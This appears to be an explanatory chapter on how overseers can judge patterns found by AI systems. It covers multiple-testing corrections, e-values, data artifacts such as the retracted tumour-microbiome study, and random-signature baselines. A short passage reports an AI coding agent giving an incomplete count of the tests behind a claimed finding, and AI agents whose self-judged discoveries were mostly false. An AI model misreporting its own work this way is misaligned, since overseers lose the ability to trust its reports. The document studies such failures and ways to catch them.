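This works only if a pattern has to pass every time and nobody hides the failures. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that, with the same R, threshold and power as here, a claim that passes at least three of ten studies has less than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Someone who saw only the three successes would greatly overestimate that chance.

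The alternative is a single, much stricter threshold, such as the 5 in 100 million that geneticists use. A million tests at that level produce an average of 0.05 false findings, or one in every twenty searches of this size. But in a study of the original size, an average of only 0.4 of the 100 real patterns would pass this threshold. The study would need about five times as many people to find 80 of the 100.

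It is fairer to compare the two methods using the same number of people. If the team pooled the four samples in the table and applied the strict threshold once, it would find about 56 real patterns and almost certainly no false ones, compared with 41 real and 6 false ones from repeated studies. Pooling is better if measurements cost nothing. Repeated studies can be cheaper, because the last one has to measure only the 176 or so patterns that are left, and they can also be done in different hospitals.

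Neither method removes errors that are not caused by chance. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of analyses that should have been negative but become findings because of faults in the design, analysis or reporting. The share of findings that are true then cannot rise above R/(R + u), however strict the threshold or large the study. If u is one in a thousand, that limit is about 9 per cent for the million patterns.

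Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the formula accepts any value of α, the significance threshold. An overseer should use that flexibility, because a result with a p-value of one in a billion deserves far more credit than one that barely passes 0.05. Ioannidis's model also sorts hypotheses into true and false, a difficulty that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses. Many biological effects are real but tiny, so the overseer also has to ask whether an effect is large enough to matter.

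### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, as the geneticists did with their million. It keeps the chance of making any false finding at 5 per cent or less however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But it is often stricter than necessary. Two lists of forty proteins that share 39 will succeed or fail together on nearly every patient, yet the correction counts them as two separate chances of a false finding.

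Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team sorts its N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k/N) α

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value. It then accepts the first k findings. In the example with five times as many people, Bonferroni finds about 80 real patterns. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 per cent would accept about 101 patterns, of which about 96 would be real. The threshold relaxes as strong findings accumulate, and here it ends up at about 5 in a million.

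In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) tried both methods on simulated data with 50 categories of particle collision, 10 of which contained a real signal. On average, Benjamini–Hochberg found 4.9 of the 10 and Bonferroni found 3.4. But Benjamini–Hochberg produced at least one false finding in 22 per cent of the simulations, compared with 4 per cent for Bonferroni. They recommend the looser Benjamini–Hochberg method for choosing what to follow up and the stricter Bonferroni method for claiming a discovery.

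A false discovery rate also describes a whole list, not a single finding later picked from it. A searcher could help doubtful patterns pass by adding many that are already known to be real, since that raises k. The basic procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Another version works for any relationship between the tests, but its threshold is about 14 times stricter for a million tests.

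### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists have to correct for the number of tests in searches where that number is not obvious. They often search for a new particle by looking for a bump in a graph of how many collisions produced each mass. If theory does not predict the particle's mass, the bump could be anywhere on the graph. Neighbouring positions share many of the same collisions, so the number of separate tests is smaller than the number of positions tried. Dividing the width of the range by the width of the bump gives a rough estimate of the number of separate tests. The correction also grows as the bump gets stronger.

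When physicists search a range of masses for a new particle, chance is more likely to produce a bump in the data somewhere in the range than at any one mass. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. To account for it, they calculate a local p-value for a bump at the exact mass where they saw one, and a global p-value for a bump at least as strong anywhere in the range. When the ATLAS team at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, reported the Higgs boson in 2012, the local p-value was 1.7 in a billion. The global p-value was 1.7 in ten million, about 100 times larger but still tiny.

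By convention, physicists claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, or "5 sigma", a level that chance alone produces about once in 3.5 million tests. Grosso and colleagues trace the argument for this threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, so several could be expected to reach 4 sigma by chance. The physicist Luis Alvarez described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

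Even a careful correction can leave out most of the search. ATLAS saw a bump at a mass of about 750 GeV in its 2015 data, with a local p-value of 0.00005 and a global p-value of 0.018. CMS, the other large experiment at the same collider, saw a weaker bump in about the same place. Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, treats the ATLAS bump as a confirmation of the CMS one and puts the probability of both arising by chance at about 5 in a million. Physicists wrote roughly 500 papers about the bump within months, but it disappeared as more data came in.

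Hooper suspects that the bump was a fluke made more likely by the many thousands of other searches at the collider. If ten thousand is the right number, the 5-in-a-million chance becomes about 5 per cent, which is unremarkable. Nobody knows the right number. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student might count only one graph, while the laboratory's director might count every analysis done there. But *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) notes that the 2016 data allowed a test that needed no correction. Physicists could ignore the 2015 data and look only at 750 GeV in the 2016 data, which showed no bump there.

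### Why a replication needs more people than the first result suggests

The winner's curse arises because a pattern is more likely to pass a threshold if chance has inflated its estimated effect. The size of the overestimate depends on the threshold and on the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts an estimate.

To pass at 0.05, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The real effects in the million-pattern example are 2.8 standard errors, the size at which 80 per cent of estimates pass. The estimates for the 80 real patterns that pass will average about 3.15 standard errors, or 12 per cent too high. At the threshold of 5 in 100 million, an estimate must be at least 5.45 standard errors from zero. Real patterns will rarely pass that threshold in a study of the original size, and the estimates for those that do will average about 5.8 standard errors,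 roughly double the true effect.

This matters when someone plans the replication. The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of people and s measures how much individual results vary. A replication with a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 threshold therefore needs a true effect d equal to 2.8 s/√n, which gives

n = 7.8 s²/d²

Because d is squared, a team that plans with an effect c times too large will recruit only 1/c² of the people it needs, or a quarter if the reported effect is double the true one. In that case, the true effect is only 1.4 standard errors in the replication, and the power is about 29 per cent instead of 80. The replication will probably fail even though the pattern is real. *The projack* lists this among the harms of the winner's curse, alongside exaggerated estimates of how much disease a variant explains.

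A safer plan uses the smallest effect that would make the pattern useful, or an estimate corrected downwards. A larger first study also helps. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* reports a simulation with a million genetic variants in which badly overestimated effects made up a smaller share of the significant effects as the sample grew from 30,000 people to 300,000.

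### When an AI system does the searching

All these corrections require knowing how large the search was. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, filled a dataset about 100 people with random numbers and asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski remarked that it had compared a lot of things, the agent replied that it had run about 25 tests and that no result remained significant after correction.

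He then started a new session with the same data. This time the agent reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001, and suggested reasons why. Multiplying that p-value by 25, the first session's count, gives 0.0025, so the correction would have let this pattern through. An overseer who asks an AI system how many tests it ran may therefore get an honest answer that is far too low, because it leaves out tests that were run in other sessions, run by other systems or never recorded. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons it discards.

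One remedy is software that makes recording each test unavoidable. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a program in which an AI system must use part of an error budget to test a hypothesis. Each discovery restores some of the budget, so the significance threshold gets stricter during a run of failures. In the paper's illustration, a p-value of 0.048 fails because the threshold is about 0.0025. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1 per cent of discoveries were false under the budget, compared with 41 per cent when every test used a threshold of 0.05. This kind of log works well for separate, explicit tests, provided that the system cannot run others outside it.

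Often there are no separate tests to log, because training a model is itself a search. Suppose the hospital measured 3,000 proteins. There are about 10^91 ways to choose forty of them, even before weighting each one. Training does not test these combinations one by one, but gradually adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. Dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by 10^91 would rule out any discovery, but treating the result as a single test would ignore the search. Grosso and colleagues explain that the effective number of tests depends on how fine a detail the model can fit, which its designers usually cannot set directly or measure.

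The hospital could measure the effect of the whole search without counting the patterns tried. It would shuffle the labels "sick" and "healthy" among the samples, which removes any real connection to the disease, and then train the system again from the beginning. If it did this 1,000 times and 10 of the shuffled runs scored as well as the original, the p-value would be about 0.01. Each shuffled run has the same freedom to search as the real one, as long as every choice is made afresh. This takes a lot of computing. Grosso and colleagues estimate that reaching the physicists' 5 sigma would take around ten million training runs. Shuffling also breaks the link between illness and morning blood samples, so a pattern that came from the blood-drawing schedule would easily outscore the shuffled runs.

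Testing the finished pattern on data the search did not use is usually simpler. However many patterns the system considered, only one is tested, and if it is false it has a 5 per cent chance of passing at the 0.05 threshold. If the system submits ten patterns, the overseer corrects for ten tests. Holding data back for the test reduces statistical power, because the search cannot use it.

A pass still does not make the pattern 95 per cent likely to be true. The first replication in the million-pattern example was a test of this kind, and only 2.5 per cent of the patterns that passed it were real. To reach 95 per cent in one step, the overseer would have to set the threshold at about 0.00007 and recruit roughly three times as many people to keep the same power. With new data, the overseer does not need to know how many patterns the system tried, but does need some idea of how often such a system's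 reports are true.

### Adding up evidence as it arrives

Overseers will often want to see the result of one test before deciding whether to run another. This is risky with ordinary p-values, because a team that keeps collecting data until p falls below 0.05 has much more than a 5 per cent chance of a false finding. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect.

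An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the claim that there is no real pattern, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting this way has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter how many bets they place or when they stop. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. Because the gambler can stake the winnings from one bet on the next, the e-values of successive tests can be multiplied.

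Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this principle. It starts with a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein in the immune system. One AI agent works out something that should be true if the gene has no such role, and designs a test of it. A second model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then writes code to run the test on existing data and obtains a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value with the formula

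e = κ p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. The published figures fit κ = 0.5, which makes e equal to 0.5/√p. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the total reaches 1/α. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the total had to reach 10.

| Test of ZAP70 | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
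| Is it active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also change the pathway's? | no result | – |
| Do rare variants in it go with relevant immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The first test halved the gambler's money, and POPPER appears to have counted the test without a result as another 0.5, judging by the final total. The hypothesis passed despite these two setbacks, which an ordinary report might have left out.

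To measure how often POPPER accepts false hypotheses, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that the hypotheses should no longer hold. POPPER accepted 10.3 per cent of the hypotheses in a collection from six fields, and 8.2 and 8.5 per cent in two sets about genes, all close to the 10 per cent limit. On the unshuffled data, it accepted between 58 and 64 per cent of the hypotheses that the researchers took to be true. When they combined the p-values by an older method from the statistician Ronald Fisher, the rate of false acceptances rose to between 17 and 31 per cent. Nine biologists and statisticians who tried one of the gene sets did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long, though nine people are too few to show that experts and POPPER perform equally well.

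The mathematical limit on errors depends on three assumptions, one of which is that if the main hypothesis is false, there is nothing to find in any of the tests. This is doubtful for the second test of ZAP70, since two genes may both be active in immune tissue without either regulating the other. Shuffling the data would remove most such coincidences, so the measured error rates probably understate the problem. The relevance check is meant to exclude tests like this, and without it false acceptances rose to 34 per cent in one of the gene sets. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 78 per cent in the same set even with the check.

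The next assumption is that the agents choose each test without having seen the data it will use. POPPER shows its design agent only the names and descriptions of the tables and columns. But the agents' training must also be independent of the data, and a language model was probably trained on many papers based on these public databases. The last assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on results already obtained, which is easy to satisfy because POPPER follows a fixed rule.

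Researchers can safely check one hypothesis repeatedly with e-values, but they must still correct for testing many hypotheses. If POPPER tested the million patterns with its limit of 10 per cent, it could accept 100,000 false ones. Keeping the chance of any false finding below 5 per cent would require an e-value of 20 million for each pattern instead of 20. An e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate however the tests are related.

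In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied that version to AI agents that look for patterns in other AI models' behaviour, such as whether a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, from about 40 per cent to nearly all of the patterns they reported were false. Testing each pattern on new queries and applying the e-value procedure cut that share to around the 10 per cent target, though the agents made 36 per cent fewer true discoveries on average.

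Error rates like these can supply the missing R. If 40 per cent of a system's past reports on similar questions were false, R is 1.5, and a new report that passes one test at the 0.05 threshold with a power of 0.8 has a 96 per cent chance of being true. If 95 per cent were false, a new report that passes the same test has a 46 per cent chance of being true.

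## Look for artifacts in the data and the pipeline

A strict threshold protects an overseer against chance patterns but not against artifacts such as the hospital's blood-drawing schedule. Differences in how people handle samples can be larger and more consistent than the effects of a disease, so a system that looks for whatever best separates sick people from healthy ones may well find those differences first.

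### The ovarian cancer test

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when it is hard to treat. In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported a way to find it early, in *Use of Proteomic Patterns in Serum to Identify Ovarian Cancer*. They put blood serum through a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass and produces a graph with thousands of points. A search program compared the graphs of 50 women who had the cancer with those of 50 who did not, and selected a pattern of five points to tell the groups apart. Nobody knew which proteins the points represented. The team tested the pattern on 116 other samples. It identified all 50 cancers, 18 of them at the earliest stage, and wrongly flagged 3 of the 66 women without the cancer. A company prepared to sell a test of this kind called OvaCheck.

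The team put data from this and two later experiments online, and Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) re-analysed them in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF Protein Patterns in Serum*. Points that separated the groups well in one experiment failed in the others. The laboratory seemed to have changed its procedure partway through one experiment. In another, the statisticians could tell cancer samples from healthy ones using a part of the graph where the machine records mostly noise. A tumour should have no effect there, so the laboratory had probably processed the two groups differently. Later data from a more precise machine showed that the laboratory had run most of the healthy samples on earlier days than most of the cancer samples. OvaCheck never reached the market.

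The 116 extra samples offered no protection because they came from the same collection and had the same flaw. Mixing the two groups in each day's run would have helped, since any drift in the machine would then have affected both equally.

### Other sources of artifacts

Contamination can be as misleading as the batch effects in the ovarian test. It occurs when material or data from elsewhere gets into the sample or the reference files. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a lung sample in which more than 54 million DNA fragments matched the genome of a fungus, *Trichosporon asahii*. Nearly all of them matched the same stretch of 80 letters, and 58 of those letters were identical to a synthetic sequence that laboratories use in DNA sequencing. The synthetic sequence had been included in the fungus's published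 genome by mistake, so any sample that contained a lot of the sequence appeared to contain a lot of the fungus.

Leakage happens when a model gets information about the answer that it won't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Sometimes researchers had used the test data to choose what to measure, or had put data from the same person in both the training set and the test set. Sometimes one of the inputs revealed the answer, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from a list of the patient's drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined models that predict civil wars. Complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than older statistical ones, but correcting the leaks eliminated that advantage.

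A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the question. In a classic example from medical imaging, Zech and colleagues studied neural networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, and found in 2018 that such networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from another source, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital.

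Labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a program that chose patients for extra care. The program predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Testing the program's predictions against actual costs would not have exposed this.

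Finally, processing can write the label into the data. Researchers often convert raw counts to make samples comparable. One popular conversion, called voom, replaces a count of r in a sample with R counts in total by

log₂( (r + 0.5) / (R + 1) × 10⁶ )

After normalisation, a count of zero becomes about −1 in a sample with a million total counts, and about 2.3 in a sample with 100,000. If one laboratory's samples tend to have low totals and that laboratory handled mostly one disease, a model could recognise the disease from the values for something that was absent from every sample.

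### Microbes in 33 types of cancer

Voom was half of the procedure behind the best-known recent artifact in biomarker research. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a US archive of DNA and RNA sequences from thousands of cancer patients. Sequencing machines read all the genetic material in a sample as short fragments, called reads, including any from bacteria and viruses. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched 18,116 of the archive's samples, from 33 types of cancer, for microbial reads. They reported that most types of cancer had their own mixture of microbes, in the blood as well as in the tumour. They could also use microbial DNA in blood plasma to distinguish 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma.

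Most of their models for telling cancers apart were 95 to 100 per cent accurate, which raised hopes of a single blood test for many cancers. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the paper received 610 citations and was key to founding the company Micronoma.

Some of the microbes seemed out of place. For example, the most useful one for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland was a virus that infects shrimp. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the original data to find out why, and identified two errors.

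The first concerned human DNA. Poore's team started with the reads that did not match the human genome, but this filter left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads in each sample, depending on the cancer. The team then compared the reads with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. Many were unfinished drafts, and some contained stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Because the database did not include the human genome, the analysis counted any human read that matched one of these stretches as bacterial. In one bladder tumour, the original analysis found 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads, while Gihawi and colleagues found one.

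To confirm the cause, they compared reads from the same tumour with a database of *Streptococcus* genomes that included the drafts. They found about 1.4 million matches, and 98 per cent of the matching reads also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the number of matches fell to 10,792. Ge and colleagues later extended the comparison to 4,550 samples and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

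The second error came from a step that was meant to remove batch effects. Several centres had sequenced the samples, so Poore's team normalised the counts, adjusting them to make the centres comparable. All 79 adrenal cancer samples had zero reads from the shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the roughly 17,500 other samples had a value that low. A model could recognise most of the adrenal cancers from that value alone.

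Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, so no method could learn anything from the counts. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. The typical model recognised 94 per cent of the tumours of its type and correctly excluded 90 per cent of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones.

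They could not tell exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suggest a likely cause in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*. Ten of the cancer types came from a single sequencing centre, so adjusting for the centre also partly adjusted for the type of cancer.

### The defence and the retraction

The original team replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that their critics had used a human genome and a microbial database that did not exist when they did their work, which is a fair defence of the researchers but does not show that their result was correct. They also found human DNA in only about 1 per cent of the genomes in their database. But as Ge and colleagues explain, the human sequences that end up in bacterial genomes often occur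 in very many copies in human DNA, so hundreds of thousands of human reads can match a single contaminated genome.

Their reply on normalisation was stronger. The procedure never received the cancer types as input. They also trained new models within each sequencing centre separately, where there were no differences between centres to correct. Models trained on the raw counts did as well as those trained on normalised counts, and relied on similar microbes. This suggests that normalisation did not create all of the signal. It does not show that the rest came from microbes in tumours, because the samples within one centre still came from different hospitals. *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and colleagues, 2025) found that within a single centre, the code for the tissue's source was enough to predict the cancer type, with a median AUROC of 0.92.

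Sepich-Poore and colleagues also reported that shuffling the labels or the counts made their models fail, but models that depended on an artifact could fail in the same way. They cited eleven papers that they said had independently verified or extended their findings. One of these used a separate group of patients and strict contamination controls, and found that bacteria differed between types of tumour. That supports the general idea, but not the particular signatures or their near-perfect accuracy.

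*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, after expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the reply. According to the notice, some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rob Knight, who led the work, called the retraction warranted but said the major conclusions were true.

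Researchers still disagree about how much of the idea is right. In a 2025 study, Gihawi and colleagues analysed 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer, using a British dataset with much weaker batch effects. They could reliably recognise only colorectal cancer. Positive results from their colorectal model were correct 95 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the typical model. Colorectal tumours also stood out in two other datasets.

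On the other side, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared two improved analyses of the US archive, one by Poore's group and one by its critics. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, the two analyses' results for that type matched each other better than they matched results for different types. They conclude that the signatures are biological and do not come from processing. But the two analyses used largely the same samples, so they would also agree about any contamination in those samples. The British data are better evidence on this point. Some tumours certainly contain microbes, especially in the bowel, mouth and cervix, but the claim that nearly every cancer has its own recognisable mixture has not withstood scrutiny.

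### How an artifact replicates

More than a dozen studies had used the faulty data before the retraction, and they appeared to extend its findings to survival, drug response and differences between ethnic groups. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin explain in their *Retraction Note* that they re-analysed their data with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew their paper. The journal *iMeta* issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about another study, on adrenal cancer.

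A pipeline can also add an artifact to data in which nobody has yet found a fault. A 2022 study of fungi in tumours, by a group that included members of Poore's team, used better methods to remove human reads but kept the same normalisation. In *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2026) checked the study's results for prostate cancer. The third most important fungus for telling tumours from healthy tissue had one read in one of the 666 samples and none in the others. Yet a simple cut-off on its normalised values flagged 55 per cent of the tumours and only about 29 per cent of the healthy samples.

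A second study that confirms the first is weak evidence if both used the same software, reference database or normalisation, even if the patients were different. *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science* (Lewandowski, 2026) warns that models can learn reproducible artifacts. It cites a review of 102 studies that used gut microbes to classify people. Only 12 per cent of them reported an AUROC from a truly independent test set.

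### A procedure for finding artifacts

An overseer can run the following checks on the forty proteins without knowing why the AI system chose them.

1. Shuffle the labels "sick" and "healthy" before the first processing step, then rerun everything. If some step uses the labels, it will write the shuffled ones into the data too, and the score will stay suspiciously high. Shuffling only after that step would hide the fault. A second version shuffles labels only among samples processed on the same day. A pattern that comes from the day of processing will then do about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones.

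2. Run blanks and other controls. Zhu and colleagues recommend blanks for every batch and at each stage, from collection to sequencing, so that anything found in them must be contamination. Measurements that cannot reflect the disease do the same job, such as the noisy part of the ovarian graph or the microbes with no reads. The overseer should also confirm that the pipeline can find something real. Ge and colleagues found large amounts of human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours.

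3. Use the forty proteins to predict the site, date and machine, and use the site, date and machine to predict the disease. In the cancer archive, Gihawi and colleagues predicted the type of cancer from the handling records alone with a median AUROC of 0.975. If handling records predict the disease as well as the proteins do, the proteins' accuracy is no evidence of a regularity. Predicting the site from the proteins is only a warning, since patients at different hospitals may really differ.

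4. Have someone else reprocess the raw data with a second pipeline. Diaz-Uriarte, Gómez de Lope and colleagues (2022), in *Ten quick tips for biomarker discovery and validation analyses using machine learning*, also advise repeating quality checks after processing, in case the processing itself has created a pattern. Coster and colleagues tried 14 combinations of normalisation and batch correction and kept only the 24 fungi that passed under all of them. A different kind of measurement is better still. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compared bacterial counts from the cancer archive with counts from an earlier study of mouth tumours that had used a method specific to bacteria. Counts from one pipeline had a correlation of 0.73 with the earlier ones, while those from the retracted method had a correlation of −0.03.

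5. Build thousands of random patterns of the same size from the same data, and see how many do as well.

### Random patterns as a baseline

*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) shows why the last check matters. The paper tested gene signatures that should have nothing to do with breast cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. Both were significantly associated with how long breast cancer patients survived. The paper also compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight were not significantly better predictors of outcome than random sets, and 11 were worse than the typical random set. Over 90 per cent of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with outcome.

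Cell division explained the associations. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and more than half of the genes active in breast tumours vary in activity with the rate of growth. When the team adjusted for growth, nearly all of the associations disappeared, for both published and random signatures.

A gene signature may predict the disease even if it does no better than random signatures, so a p-value against "no association" cannot show that its particular genes are special. If random sets of forty proteins separated the hospital's patients from its volunteers, either the disease affects many proteins in the blood or the staff handled the two groups differently.

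*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) applied the same idea to Kosmos, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses on its own. The paper checked three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer.

One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control the response to DNA damage. In the four cell types with complete data, the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction, and 76 per cent of random five-gene sets had a correlation at least as strong. The audit calls the hypothesis refuted, which is too strong a conclusion. With only four cell types, even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve, so these data could hardly have confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

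Kosmos also proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly certain groups of other genes respond to radiation in breast cancer cells. Across 16 types of cell, OGT had a correlation of 0.23, which 34 per cent of random genes matched. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39 per cent of random genes matched.

The remaining hypothesis was a 12-gene signature for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, its concordance index, a version of the AUROC for the time until an event, was 0.613. That is not much better than chance, though it beat about 98 per cent of random 12-gene signatures. The audit classed the result as ambiguous because 37 per cent of the random signatures had at least as large a hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk rises with the score. The concordance index is probably the fairer comparison,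 because the size of a hazard ratio depends on the units of the score.

Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, which is generous because 0.39 per cent of 10,000 random genes is still 39 genes. If Kosmos chose CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for the strongest correlation, it would have found one about this strong even with nothing to discover. Nusrat and Nusrat also acknowledge as a limitation that the audit used the same data Kosmos had analysed. CDO1 is still a good candidate for a test on other cells.

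### What the checks miss

These checks find only the artifacts that someone thought to look for. To test whether the proteins predict the time of day, the overseer must suspect that the time matters, and the nurses must have recorded it. Even then, if the schedule matched the diagnosis exactly, no analysis of those samples could separate their effects, and the overseer would need new samples.

Poore's team had looked for artifacts. They discarded up to 92.3 per cent of the sequence data in their strictest attempt to remove contamination, but the step they used to correct for batch effects produced the false signatures. Their critics became suspicious because the signatures included a shrimp virus, which makes no sense in a human tumour. Critics would have no such clue if a pattern consisted of forty ordinary blood proteins, or of ingredients nobody can name.

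## Restate the pattern in a form people can test

When a pattern is hard to read, an overseer can try to find out what the model relies on and state it as a simple hypothesis, for example that three of the forty proteins are higher in patients than in healthy people. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call this kind of work "learning from the learners".

Researchers then test the hypothesis on new cases without using the model. If the hypothesis passes, the overseer can use it without trusting the model or the explanation it came from. If it fails, the model's predictions may still be sound, because the explanation may have left out something they depend on.

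### Tools for finding what a model relies on

A neural network converts each input into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers can record the activations for inputs with a known property, such as the length of a piece of DNA, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict that property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, though the network may not use it.

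A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, which researchers try to identify from the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Attribution estimates how much each feature, or each part of the input, contributed to an answer. A common method is to calculate how much the answer would change if that feature or part changed slightly.

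Distillation means building a small model that does roughly what a large one does. The small model can be simple enough to write on one page, such as a weighted sum of ten measurements.

All these tools can mislead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, can be wrong and can lead people to see what they expect. They add that methods that look for known concepts can give different answers depending on the example data.

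### An Alzheimer's test reduced to eleven measurements

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The fragments carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active and differ between cell types. Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for neuroscience, trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA sequences and their methyl groups. The company then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease from blood, using samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and those with and without it were similar in age and sex.

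The classifier worked well, but nobody knew what it relied on. Prima Mente investigated with Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining neural networks, as described in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026). Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the team expected methylation to matter most. Probes accurately recovered both methylation and fragment length from the classifier's activations. But when the team combined a sparse autoencoder with attribution, they found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

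Fragment length plausibly matters for biological reasons. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, and one spool and its connecting stretch protect a fragment about 167 letters long. Fragments of other lengths can indicate that the DNA was packed differently or that the cell died differently. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours.

The team could now hypothesize, without mentioning Pleiades, that fragment lengths in certain regions of the genome differ between people with and without Alzheimer's. To test this, they calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They resampled the 81 people 100 times, picked the most useful measurements each time, and kept the 11 picked in at least 90 rounds. They then used a logistic regression, which is essentially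 a weighted sum, to turn these 11 into a prediction.

The researchers tested this small model, and similar models built from markers that others had already proposed, on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

| Small model built from | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
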